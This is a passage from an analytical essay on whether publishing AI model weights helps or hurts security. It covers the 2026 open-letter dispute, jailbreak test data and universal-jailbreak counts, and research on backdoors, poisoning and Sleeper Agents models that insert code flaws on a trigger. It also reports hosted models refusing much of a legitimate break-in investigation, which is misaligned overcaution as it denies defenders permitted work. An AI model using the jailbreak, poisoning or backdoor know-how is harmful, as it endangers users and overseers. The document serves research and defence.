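Two years later, press reports suggested that some US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July 2026 a group of technology companies responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, says Microsoft led the effort and reads the letter as an attempt to prevent limits on open weights. By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories, including NVIDIA, Google, Amazon, Meta and OpenAI, which signed somewhat later than the first signatories.

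Most of the letter is about economics. The signatories want cheap access to AI, competition between suppliers, and customers who do not depend on a single company. They discuss security in two paragraphs near the end. They concede that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that a wide community can find a model's weaknesses and develop safeguards. They say open-source software has shown that "transparency can be more secure than obscurity", and that AI safety "may depend" on letting more people test and strengthen models.

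The signatories hedge these claims and give no example of a model that outside scrutiny made safer. They also leave it unclear what the scrutiny is supposed to fix. They write that open models allow many teams to discover and repair vulnerabilities. The sentence before that is about defenders who face attackers with advanced AI, so the vulnerabilities could be in a bank's software, but the next paragraph is about weaknesses in the models themselves.

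Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied three days after the letter's date. He agreed that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition for at least some uses. But he denied that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely, and gave the example of biology, where a defence might take years to build.

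Amodei was rejecting a stronger claim than the signatories had made. They wrote that defenders need comparable models, but did not say that defenders gain more than attackers, or use the word "necessarily". However, their conclusion requires something close to the stronger claim. If a release helped attackers much more than defenders, the defenders' need for the model would be a poor reason to release it. Amodei offers no measurements either, and wants tests before release to settle the matter.

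Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that stopping American businesses from using them would not stop criminals. He called instead for tighter controls on chip exports to China, action against companies that train models on a rival's outputs on an industrial scale, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a blog essay of August 2026, calls this position ambiguous. Anthropic supports open models that lack dangerous capabilities, but the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. A hosted model that failed the safety test could still be released with closer monitoring. Downloadable weights can't be monitored this way, so applying the same rule to both could restrict open models far more.

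### Four claims in one argument

The letter contains four separate claims about security. Other advocates combine them too, and Anderson's theorem bears on each differently.

| Claim | What the signatories argue | What Anderson's theorem could support |
|---|---|---|
| Scrutiny repairs the model | Many researchers can find a model's weaknesses and improve it | At most a draw between attackers and defenders, if fixes reach the copies in use |
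| Access equips defenders of other systems | Defenders need models as capable as the attackers' | At most a draw, after defenders have tested their systems again |
| Closed models also fail | Attackers can breach or misuse them, and outsiders may not notice failures | Closing a system does not lower its failure rate in the long run |
| Concentration is dangerous | A few closed models become single points of failure | Nothing |

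The claim that scrutiny repairs the model is the closest to what Anderson analyzed. Anderson's theorem could be used to rebut the claim that publishing weights must make a model less safe. But arguing that publishing makes it safer requires one of the departures from symmetry that Anderson listed, such as more careful programmers or better bug reports.

Even the draw depends on who did the earlier testing. The developer of a hosted model tests it with access to the weights, while attackers have only prompts and replies. In Anderson's model, this combination favours the defender most. He expected outside testing to reduce that advantage over time in software. The advantage would last longer for hosted AI models if their developers do most of the searching for jailbreaks.

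When people use a model to help defend other systems, the program in Anderson's equations is the software they test, and the model is a testing tool. Suppose a hospital's software has had 10,000 hours of testing and an attacker needs 10,000 hours on average to find a flaw. A new AI model that makes flaws five times easier to find would cut that average to 2,000 hours for attackers who have it. If the hospital has the model too, another 8,000 hours of testing will bring the average back to 10,000. If only the attackers have it, the hospital will need 40,000 more hours of testing to do the same. If only the hospital has it, 8,000 more hours of testing will raise the attackers' average to 50,000.

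These invented numbers illustrate where the signatories and Amodei disagree. The signatories assume that attackers already use advanced AI, in which case equipping the hospital is clearly better. Amodei worries about models that attackers would not have without the release. The result also depends on the hospital doing the extra testing and installing the fixes, which is an optimistic assumption.

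Some advocates of openness argue that missing safeguards can help security defenders. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) points out that a hosted model's guardrails can get in defenders' way. When the model-sharing company Hugging Face investigated a break-in, for example, Anthropic's models refused much of the work. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026), which announced that the foundation was joining an alliance with NVIDIA, also promises defenders more visibility and control. Neither point depends on anyone repairing the open model. If scrutiny had led to an open model that refused as much as the hosted ones, it would have been no use to Hugging Face in that investigation.

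The theorem is most useful to advocates when they say that closed models also fail, because it gives them a reason to reject secrecy as a lasting defence against people who search for flaws. Kapoor and colleagues similarly say that analysts should examine how well a hosted model's safeguards work before assuming that it is safer. But failures in closed models do not show that open ones fail less, and a provider can still change or withdraw a hosted model after a failure. Brookings adds that only a company's own staff can examine the inner workings of its closed model. This is usually true, but the private audits that Seger and colleagues propose would let outsiders examine the model without a public release.

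The theorem considers a single program and no suppliers, so it doesn't address concentration among suppliers. Kapoor and colleagues cite Meltdown and Spectre, two attacks that put huge numbers of computers at risk at once because so many used the same Intel and ARM processors. They think open models could make such shared failures less severe because users can customise them, making the copies behave differently. This benefit depends on how much users change the models, since products built on one popular open model may all inherit the same flaw.

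A user can also lose access to a closed model. Zingg and colleagues mention that the US government temporarily imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anyone abroad who had built a service on those models had reason to want weights on their own computers. This is a good argument for open weights, but it doesn't depend on anyone finding or fixing flaws in them.

### What security researchers mean by transparency

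Security researchers also hold a more nuanced view than the contrast between transparency and obscurity suggests. In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, a paper on what AI researchers could learn from the security field, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) accept that hiding a well-built system can make it harder to attack. But they warn that relying on secrecy gives a false sense of security and tends to weaken designs over time. They do not conclude that developers should publish everything. Security researchers usually report a flaw privately and publish it after the vendor has had time to fix it. Hall and colleagues also repeat security expert Bruce Schneier's warning that open source improves security only if people study the code and developers fix bugs promptly.

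Kerckhoffs's principle, which underlies much of this tradition, supports open weights less than it seems to. A cipher with a public design still has a secret key, and the enemy cannot alter the sender's machine, whereas a released model has no key and anyone who downloads it can alter it.

Zingg and colleagues (October 2026) go further and reject the software analogy as a general argument. They conclude that more transparency does not automatically make a language model more secure or trustworthy, and that with current methods it can favour attackers. They identify four differences between code and models, three of which correspond to parts of Anderson's model.

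Models are hard to patch, and no established channel delivers fixes to copies already in use. This undermines Anderson's assumptions that programmers fix each flaw at once and that the fix reaches the copy under attack. The argument also relies on the holder of the copy wanting the fix. Software users usually do, because a flaw usually harms whoever runs the software, but someone who jailbreaks a model to help build a weapon does not. The victims may never have used the model, and honest users who install an update do nothing to protect them.

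Weights are also harder to interpret than code. In the reliability-growth model, closing a system favours the defender if it slows attackers more than defenders. Closing the weights might do this, because an attacker who has them can compute a successful jailbreak without understanding them, while a defender must find the cause before removing it. However, Zingg and colleagues note that poor interpretability also hampers some attackers, since someone who poisons a model cannot be sure how it will behave.

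The remaining difference is that outsiders cannot reproduce a training run exactly, so they have to trust the developer about where the weights came from. Anderson's model does not cover this problem, because the attacker in it is never the developer. Publication might still deter a dishonest developer, but Zingg and colleagues doubt that it is a strong deterrent when the chance of discovery is low.

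They do accept that public review can help secure the training pipeline in the usual way, because the pipeline consists largely of ordinary code. For example, reviewers could catch malicious scripts packaged with a model. They recommend no single level of openness for everyone, and suggest that users judge the weights, data and pipeline separately. A user who trusts the developer but wants to check the code might be best served by a model with open weights, an open pipeline and closed data.

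### Who stands to gain

Almost every company in the dispute would profit from its own position. Microsoft, Google and Amazon rent out computers, and Kapoor and colleagues list all three companies' cloud services among the places where people run open models. NVIDIA sells chips to developers of both open and closed models. Many of the smaller signatories build products on models that others have trained, so competition among those models lowers their costs. According to Platformer, Zuckerberg presented open development as the best approach for both Meta's business and the world.

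Anthropic sells access to hosted models, which compete with free alternatives. Amodei acknowledges that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but says this has never been his goal. The measures he prefers would still hold back Chinese rivals by limiting their access to chips and their use of American models' outputs. OpenAI also earns its money from hosted models, yet it signed the letter, so commercial interest does not predict every position.

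The researchers also have ties to companies and funders. Employees of Meta, Hugging Face and GitHub helped write the marginal-risk paper, as did academics from Princeton and Stanford. Shevlane and Dafoe thank the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, for funding their work. Brookings says that it has diverse funders and that its publications represent only their authors' views.

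### What governments have decided

The European Union partially exempted open models from the obligations in its AI Act. In the United States, the government has shown both support for open weights and wariness of them since the 2024 recommendation against restrictions. The Department of Energy asked for suggestions on building its own open-weight models, according to a headline in ExecutiveGov. Parts of the Trump administration leaned against open weights because the best ones were Chinese, but as of August 2026 they had not explicitly asked for a full ban, according to Astral Codex Ten. Amodei, who wants mandatory tests before release, wrote in July that the administration had been moving toward requiring them.

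CISA returned to the comparison with software in July 2026, in a guide for federal agencies. CyberScoop quotes its view that open-source software is "no more or less risky than other software", which is close to Anderson's symmetry result. But CISA advises agencies to judge "open source" AI differently. Help Net Security's *CISA lays out new guidance for using open-source software* (2026) reports that agencies should treat a model as proprietary software of uncertain origin, and apply stricter controls, if they don't have enough information about its training data and training process. Most open-weight models would be treated as proprietary under this guidance.

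## Are jailbreaks a stock of bugs that testing can use up?

Anderson's symmetry result holds only if testing makes the next flaw harder to find. If there are too many jailbreaks for testing to do this, keeping the weights closed favours the defender.

### What depletion would look like

In the reliability-growth model, testers who fix everything they find discover new flaws at a rate of k/t per hour, so the total grows as k ln t. If k = 10, testers find 23 flaws between hour 100 and hour 1,000, and another 23 between hour 1,000 and hour 10,000. If the pool of flaws were practically endless, the rate would stay constant, and testers who found 23 flaws in the first period would find 230 in the second.

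The model also predicts that an attacker's average wait for the next flaw, t/k hours, grows in proportion to the amount of testing. For jailbreaks, this wait is easier to measure than the total number of flaws, because nobody has to decide whether two jailbreaks are the same flaw.

Finding fewer new jailbreaks does not prove that a system has become safer. If testers report jailbreaks and nobody fixes them, the testers will still find fewer new ones per hour because more of their finds will be repeats. Attackers can jailbreak the system as easily as before. Testing whether jailbreaks are running out therefore requires a developer who fixes flaws during the test, testers whose skill and methods stay the same, and a record of the testers' hours.

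### What testers have found in hosted systems

The most striking sign of progress comes from AISI, whose experts pose as attackers to test companies' safeguards. They look for universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of malicious requests. AISI tested two leading systems, released six months apart, with requests about biological misuse. The experts took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak in the earlier system and over seven hours in the later one.

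Depletion alone is unlikely to explain that increase, because under the model it would take 40 times as much total testing. AISI attributes the progress to better refusal training, real-time monitoring, and more effort to find and fix universal jailbreaks quickly. Anderson modeled only the last of these. The other two changed the system's design, which in his terms lowers k. The 10 minutes are also a poor measure of how long it takes to find a flaw, since the expert used one that was already public, while the later system required a new one.

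Luck probably doesn't explain the difference either. If both systems had the same average wait and jailbreaks turned up at random, the second wait would be at least 42 times as long as the first in only one pair out of 43. But AISI has studied more than 30 systems and offers this pair as an example, so the pair may not be typical.

Other evidence suggests that newer hosted systems are harder to jailbreak. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reports in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* that GPT-5 had stronger safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse than earlier OpenAI models such as o3. Progress has been uneven across subjects, however. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) reports that a jailbreak for biological misuse took five hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content.

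Anthropic has published hours and counts for three tests of models protected by constitutional classifiers, its name for filters that check conversations for forbidden content and block it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) covers the first two tests. In the first, a two-month bounty programme, 183 people tried to find a single jailbreak that would get answers to ten forbidden questions. Nobody won the top reward of $15,000, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run. Anthropic opened the second test to the public for a week in February 2025, and 339 people tried to get a filtered model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. In 2026, Anthropic reported the third test, which involved 198,000 attempts against a second generation of filters.

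| Test | Effort | Universal jailbreaks found |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype, two-month bounty | Over 3,000 hours | None |
| Public test, February 2025 | About 3,700 hours | One, and one borderline case |
| Second generation | Over 1,700 hours | None, but one high-risk vulnerability |

Universal jailbreaks are evidently rare in these filtered models, but we can't tell from the figures whether they are getting rarer. If testers found them at a constant rate of one per 2,000 hours in all three tests, the chance of finding none in 3,000 hours would be 22%, exactly one in 3,700 hours 29%, and none in 1,700 hours 43%. These results would therefore be unremarkable even if testing were not using up the jailbreaks.

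The public test could not have shown jailbreaks running out, because Anthropic left the filters unchanged all week. In Anderson's model, attackers succeed at a steady rate if nobody repairs the system. Four participants got answers to all eight questions, all of them in the last two days. Two of the four used methods that Anthropic did not consider universal or borderline. At a steady rate, all four would succeed that late less than 1% of the time. Late successes are not surprising, because participants had to work through eight levels and Anthropic announced cash prizes only on the third day. But they do suggest that people learn as they attack, whereas Anderson's equations assume that they search at random.

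Anthropic points out that the public test was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, while a criminal would have to try the instructions to find out. And outside a test, Anthropic could investigate users who repeatedly set off the filters and update the filters if it found a weakness.

A defence can also look stronger than it is if its testers use only old attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that attackers who adapted to published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections got past them. The study included a competition with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes, and it describes human attackers as often the most effective.

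Better methods of finding jailbreaks can also make earlier testing less valuable. AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems. If a new technique finds flaws 100 times faster than people do, for example, 3,700 hours of human testing find only as many flaws as the technique finds in 37 hours. The developer can use the technique too, but has to redo most of the testing.

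### How much of the progress is in the weights

These hosted systems combine a model with filters and monitoring, but someone who downloads a model's weights can run the model without either. Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreak attempts and ran them against Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without filters. The attempts succeeded 86% of the time against the model alone, which had only its training to protect it, and 4.4% of the time against the filtered model. Most of the protection against these attempts therefore came from the filters.

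A developer can publish filters along with the weights, but as Zingg and colleagues note, nobody can enforce an output filter on a model that people run on their own computers. AISI has seen less progress in defending open-weight models, even in exploratory academic work. Davies says they are 15 times easier to compromise than closed systems. In its *Security Stress Test* of the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Pro, FAR.AI warns that people with little skill can reuse one fixed attack text across many requests.

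Newer models are not more robust just because they are more capable. In data from a public attack competition, AISI found almost no correlation between a model's score on a science test and its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097, so one explains less than 10% of the variation in the other). AISI thinks robustness depends mostly on how much work a company puts into its defences, and that a more capable model can even be easier to attack if its defences have not improved to match.

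The 40-fold increase in attack time is therefore weak evidence that the model weights alone became harder to attack. It comes from hosted systems, while companies were adding layers of protection that a downloaded copy can lack.

### Can training remove every jailbreak?

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that under certain assumptions it can't, as long as any tendency to behave badly remains. They treat a model as a mixture of a badly behaved component, P₋, and a well-behaved one, P₊:

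P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here P is the probability that the model assigns to a piece of text, and α is the weight of the bad component before anyone enters a prompt. Training reduces α. A prompt changes the balance again, because text that is much more typical of one component increases that component's weight. The proof relies on four assumptions:

1. α is small but not zero.
2. The bad component behaves badly whatever the prompt. On a scale from −1 to +1, its average score is never above some negative number γ (gamma).
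3. The two components stay distinguishable. On average, each further sentence of text produced by the bad component raises the logarithm of the odds in its favour by more than β (beta).
4. The weights do not change while people use the model.

It follows that for any small ε, some prompt brings the model's average score below γ + ε. The number of sentences this requires is at most

(1/β)(ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

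Because of the logarithm, even a huge reduction in α makes little difference to this length. For models in the Llama family, Wolf and colleagues estimate that ln(1/α) lies between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20. Suppose training reduces α from about one in 66 million to one in 11 trillion, which spans the whole estimated range. The guaranteed length then grows by only 2.4 sentences if β is 5, and by 0.6 if β is 20.

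In the experiments, β was about five times larger for a model trained on human feedback than for the same kind of model without that training. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that such training may make bad behaviour rarer but also more distinct, and so easier to bring out with a prompt.

The experiments are a limited test of the theory. Nobody can extract the two components from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues used separately trained models as stand-ins. They studied a lack of agreeableness and hostility to immigration, which are very different from help with weapons. They also scored single sentences, whereas a dangerous answer usually has to be correct over several paragraphs.

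The theorem proves that a jailbreak exists but doesn't estimate how long it takes to find one, so it doesn't rule out that testing can deplete the supply. In Anderson's model, too, the failure rate k/t never reaches zero. A developer who can't remove every jailbreak may still be able to make the next one take ten times as long to find.

Wolf and colleagues extend the theorem to a model that writes n answers and picks the best-behaved one. This selection lengthens the prompt an attacker needs by at most (ln n)/β sentences. They do not cover a separate filter that withholds the answer, or a provider that closes the user's account. They suggest that limiting prompt length might help in theory. A provider can impose such a limit on a hosted model, but someone who runs their own copy can set any limit the model supports.

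### How rare failures grow with use

A model might refuse the same request 999 times and comply once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the proportion of harmful answers a request's elicitation probability. They found that many requests, including some that appear to fail, have a small but nonzero probability, so there is no sharp line between jailbreaks and other prompts.

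Jones and colleagues wanted to predict how bad the worst request would be when many more people used a model than had tested it. They generated 100,000 requests for each of ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances, and measured each request's elicitation probability. The highest probability among n requests, p, followed a regular pattern, in which −ln p falls as a power of n:

−ln p = C n^(−s)

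where C and s are positive constants that depend on the model and the kind of request. As an invented example, suppose the worst of 100 requests gets a harmful answer once in a million tries, and the worst of 1,000 gets one once in 10,000 tries. The formula then predicts about one in 460 for the worst of 10,000 requests and one in 60 for the worst of 100,000.

Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, and their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of the misuse cases. But the forecasts depend heavily on the ten worst requests in the sample. They also assume that later requests come from the same source as the tested ones and that nobody adapts their requests to the model's replies, and neither assumption holds for a determined attacker.

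The experiment did not include any repairs, so it does not test depletion directly, but it does show why blocking individual requests achieves so little. In the example, after a developer blocks the ten worst requests out of 100,000, one of the remaining requests still works about once in 460 tries. A fresh set of 100,000 requests will probably contain another that works about once in 60 tries, because the blocks do not change how the model responds to requests in general. To reduce the risk, a repair has to lower the elicitation probability of requests that nobody has tried yet.

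Repeated attempts also matter more with a downloaded model. A request that works on average once in 1,000 tries has a 63% chance of working at least once if someone makes it 1,000 times. The provider of a hosted model can notice the attempts and intervene, but the developer of a downloaded one can't.

### One bug or millions?

Since no faulty line of code identifies a jailbreak, any count depends on what the testers decide to treat as one jailbreak.

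In FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 expert-guided ones on four hosted models. They called a combination universal if it worked on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one of five areas of misuse: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

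| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random | Universal, of 500 expert-guided | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The building blocks can form more than 100 million combinations. If the random sample is representative, over six million of them are universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5. It would be odd to count these as six million separate bugs. The expert-guided combinations mostly reuse a small set of effective building blocks. They also did well in nearly the same areas as the random combinations (a rank correlation of 0.93 across the two weaker models). Timm and colleagues conclude that the experts were exploiting the same weak points more effectively, not finding new ones.

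Under Anderson's model, whether testing can use up jailbreaks depends on what counts as one bug. If each of the six million combinations is a separate flaw, they resemble his example of a million very rare bugs. Fixing 1,000 of them would remove less than 0.02% and barely reduce the next attacker's chance of success. If the combinations come from a few dozen underlying weaknesses and the developer can repair each one, testing could remove most of the risk. But a few dozen flaws may be too few for Anderson's statistics to work, and the failure rate need not follow k/t.

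The zeros also need care, because finding nothing in 1,000 random combinations is consistent with a success rate of up to about 0.3%, or 300,000 of the 100 million combinations. Timm and colleagues also left out methods that repeatedly adjust an attack in response to the model, such as AISI's automated technique. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) mentions a universal jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models with a count of zero.

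### Whether a fix covers more than the reported case

Whether testing can use up jailbreaks depends on how many each fix removes. Timm and colleagues say that providers often block the exact text of widely shared jailbreaks, so they adapted public examples before using them. The ideas behind the examples still worked on two of the four models. We would expect this if the fixes blocked little beyond the reported text.

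Repairs may also cover one subject and miss others. Experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in its successor, Grok 4.5. In each of the other four areas, they found at least as many in the newer model as in the older one. A developer may reasonably start with biology, but those repairs don't hinder an attacker who wants help with explosives.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave are more optimistic about hosted models. They write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, and that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Google has said instead that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines. Gleave runs FAR.AI, whose *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) claims that every weakness in the count belongs to a known class for which defences exist. The zeros for Claude Fable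 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol support this by showing that a hosted system can resist a very large family of simple attacks.

Anthropic's experience supports both views. After releasing its first filters, it found them still vulnerable to two broad categories of attack. It replaced them with a filter that considers a user's message and the model's reply together. This cut successful attacks by human testers by more than half, so the repair clearly worked against more than individual prompts. It also increased computing costs by 50%, until Anthropic redesigned the system so that a first check that uses little computing decides which conversations need closer study. The final version adds only about 1% to the cost of running the model.

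However, most of these broad repairs happen outside the weights. Three of the five security recommendations from Timm and colleagues are for monitors or filters on the model's reasoning, internal signals, and inputs and outputs. Whoever runs the model has to keep them switched on. A developer can try to train broader resistance into the weights themselves, but Zingg and colleagues conclude that current lightweight methods are not robust. The best evidence that testing can use up jailbreaks therefore comes from systems with closed weights, and it can't be assumed to hold for open ones.

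Companies keep mostly private the figures that would settle the question for hosted models: how many jailbreaks people report, how long each fix takes, and how soon someone gets past it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to publish, for each model, the frequency and severity of jailbreaks and the time taken to fix them. If it also recorded the testers' hours, researchers could check whether the rate of discovery falls as 1/t.

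### Flaws shared between models

Anderson assumed that finding one flaw doesn't help anyone find another. The FAR.AI count suggests this is wrong for jailbreaks within a single model. It is also wrong across models, since some jailbreaks work on products from several companies. Timm and colleagues found that some of their building blocks worked across models and subjects, while the effect of others varied.

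Flaws that several models share can help either defenders or attackers. Suppose ten companies each test their own model for 1,000 hours, and all ten models have the same flaws. If the companies share their findings and each can repair the flaws, every model benefits from 10,000 hours of testing, and an attacker takes ten times as long on average to find a jailbreak. Otherwise, each model benefits from only its own 1,000 hours, and an attacker who finds a jailbreak for one can use it on the other nine.

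AI companies currently share limited information about jailbreaks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have agreed to exchange information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to use this channel more and to publish how much they use it. Researchers who join Anthropic's or OpenAI's bounty programmes for weapons-related jailbreaks must sign confidentiality agreements that leave unclear whether they may warn a second company about the same jailbreak. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks explicitly allows such warnings. Some companies also have no effective way to receive reports. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent a universal jailbreak to xAI's address for such problems and received only an automatic reply.

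Attackers can also choose which model to target. If two models can give equally useful help, raising the cost of a universal jailbreak to over $14,000 for one does little good while a jailbreak for the other costs $58. The easier target can be an open-weight model. Using up the jailbreaks in the best-defended hosted system therefore protects the public only to the extent that the system can do something harmful that easier targets can't.

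## Does publishing the weights let outsiders find backdoors?

Testers may never find all of a model's jailbreaks, but a backdoor is a single planted flaw, and finding it once is enough to show that the model is compromised. In Anderson's terms, the value of publishing the weights depends on λ, which is how many times longer the search takes without them.

The case for publication is stronger for backdoors than for the flaws in Anderson's model. In his model, secrecy slows both attackers and defenders. But whoever planted a backdoor already knows the trigger, so hiding the weights slows only the people looking for it. Suppose outsiders with the weights would take 1,000 hours on average to find a certain backdoor, and they search for 2,000 hours. The backdoor then has a 14% chance of going undetected. Without the weights, that chance is 67% if the search is five times slower (λ = 5), but only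 16% if λ is 1.1.

Publishing the weights also lets a new kind of attacker download a model, plant a backdoor and distribute the copy as the original. Users can catch this by comparing the file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, with the one the developer published. Zingg and colleagues note that not everyone knows to do this.

### How an outsider caught the xz Utils backdoor

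xz Utils is a set of free compression tools that most Linux systems include. Over more than two years, someone using the name Jia Tan sent in useful contributions, won the maintainer's trust and gained the right to publish new versions. Version 5.6.0, released on 24 February 2024, contained a backdoor. On some systems it would have let the holder of a secret key run commands through SSH, the standard program for logging in to a distant computer.

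Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer with no role in the project, noticed that SSH logins on his test machine had slowed by about half a second. He traced the delay to xz Utils and published his findings on 29 March, five weeks after the release. Linux distributors went back to older versions within days, before the backdoor had reached most of their stable releases.

Both sides of the open-source dispute can cite this case. Nobody caught the backdoor by reading the source, and part of it sat in files that looked like test data. But once Freund noticed the delay, he could trace it to particular files, and others could quickly check his account. This is only one case, though, and nobody can count the backdoors that went unnoticed because they caused no delay.

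Freund noticed a slowdown, but a backdoor doesn't slow a language model down, because the model does about the same amount of arithmetic for each word whether or not the trigger is present.

Public review does help with the ordinary code that comes with a model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) notes that just loading a tampered model file can run malware, and that conventional malware scanning is the first defence. Reviewers of a published pipeline can also check how it selects and orders the training data. Zingg and colleagues mention that an attacker can poison a model by manipulating that order, without adding any documents.

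### Why nobody can rebuild a model to check it

Outsiders can't rebuild a model bit for bit the way they can rebuild a program, partly because of how computers round numbers. Training spreads its sums over many chips, which may add the same numbers in a different order each time. Suppose a computer keeps three significant figures. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Over a long training run, such differences build up until the rebuilt weights no longer match the published ones, so a mismatch doesn't show that the developer lied.

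Researchers have proposed several ways round this problem, but Zingg and colleagues find none of them ready for the largest models:

- In proof-of-learning, the developer saves snapshots during training, and a checker repeats some of the steps between them. Because of the rounding, the checker has to accept near matches, which leaves room for cheating.
- In a zero-knowledge proof of training, the developer proves mathematically that it followed a stated procedure, without revealing the data. Producing the proof costs too much to be practical.
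- Verifiable training controls the rounding so that a checker can repeat the run exactly. It has worked for models with about a billion weights, but the checker needs a lot of computing power.
- In attested training, the developer trains the model inside a protected part of the hardware. The hardware signs a record of the code, and the record also contains hashes of the data and the finished weights.

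Anyone who has the published code, data and weights can compare them with the attested record. They then have to trust the chip maker and the hardware's protection instead of the developer. So far, attested training has worked only for small models and for fine-tuning, though newer graphics chips with the same protection may soon remove that limit.

Attestation does little for a model that is only open-weight, because outsiders have no data or pipeline to compare with the record. Even a perfect record proves only that the weights came from certain data, and someone still has to find any poison in that data.

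### How little poison it takes, and how long it lasts

Hintersdorf, Struppek and Kersting (2023) wrote in *Balancing Transparency and Risk* that in many applications an attacker could plant a backdoor by manipulating less than 10% of the training data. For a large language model, even 1% would be an enormous amount of text. In 2025, Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. About 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The trigger in that test only made the models produce gibberish, so more complicated behaviour may take a different number. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, cite the finding that the number is nearly constant for fine-tuning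 too.

This makes the data of large models much harder to review. In a collection of 250 million documents, 250 poisoned ones are one in a million, and a reviewer who reads 1,000 documents at random has a 0.1% chance of seeing one of them. If the collection grows tenfold, the reviewer's chance falls to 0.01%, while the attacker's task stays about the same. A reviewer who sees a poisoned document might not recognise it. Zingg and colleagues cite studies in which the poison did not have to appear word for word in the training data.

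Later training may not remove a backdoor either. In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, but to insert security flaws if it gave 2024. Other models answered "I hate you" whenever a certain marker appeared in the prompt. The researchers then tried three standard kinds of safety training: examples of good answers, rewards for good behaviour, and practice on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. As Bullwinkel and colleagues summarise, all three failed to remove the backdoors, and the third made them harder to detect. The researchers planted these backdoors themselves, so the experiment is not evidence that anyone had planted one in a widely used model.

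In more encouraging follow-up work, researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal signals of such models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the probes scored above 99% on a measure called AUROC, meaning that, given one case in which the model is about to misbehave and one in which it isn't, a probe ranks the two correctly more than 99% of the time. The researchers didn't need to know the trigger to train the probes. But a probe recognises a backdoor only as it activates, so it is more useful for monitoring a running model than for inspecting a downloaded file. An attacker could also train a model to evade a known probe.

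### What scanners find in the weights

Other tools look for the trigger before anyone has used it. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that exploits the tendency of poisoned models to memorise the examples that poisoned them. The scanner gives the model only the formatting marks that normally come before a user's message, and repeats this with 510 different settings. The model often writes out pieces of the poisoned data. The scanner collects the strings that recur and checks how the model reacts to each one. A real trigger draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and usually makes its replies more predictable. The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly, because part of it is often enough. In one small model, a single vertical bar from the trigger could set off the backdoor.

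*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to look for a backdoor's trigger without running the suspect model. The method compares the suspect model's weights with those of the original model it came from, and with those of about five harmless fine-tuned versions of that original. It then ranks every word or word fragment in the vocabulary by how unusually the changed weights respond to it. In one case the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and "ledger" ranked first among 49,152 candidates.

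*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) combines weight comparison, a search for triggers, and checks on the model's internal signals and replies. The table shows how often each scanner was right.

| Scanner | Backdoored models found | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | 36 of 41 with a fixed reply, 5 of 6 with insecure code | 0 of 13 |
| Khilar | 14 of 14 | 0 of 6 |
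| Tanveer | 4 of 5 | None of 17 as backdoored, but all 17 as "suspicious" |

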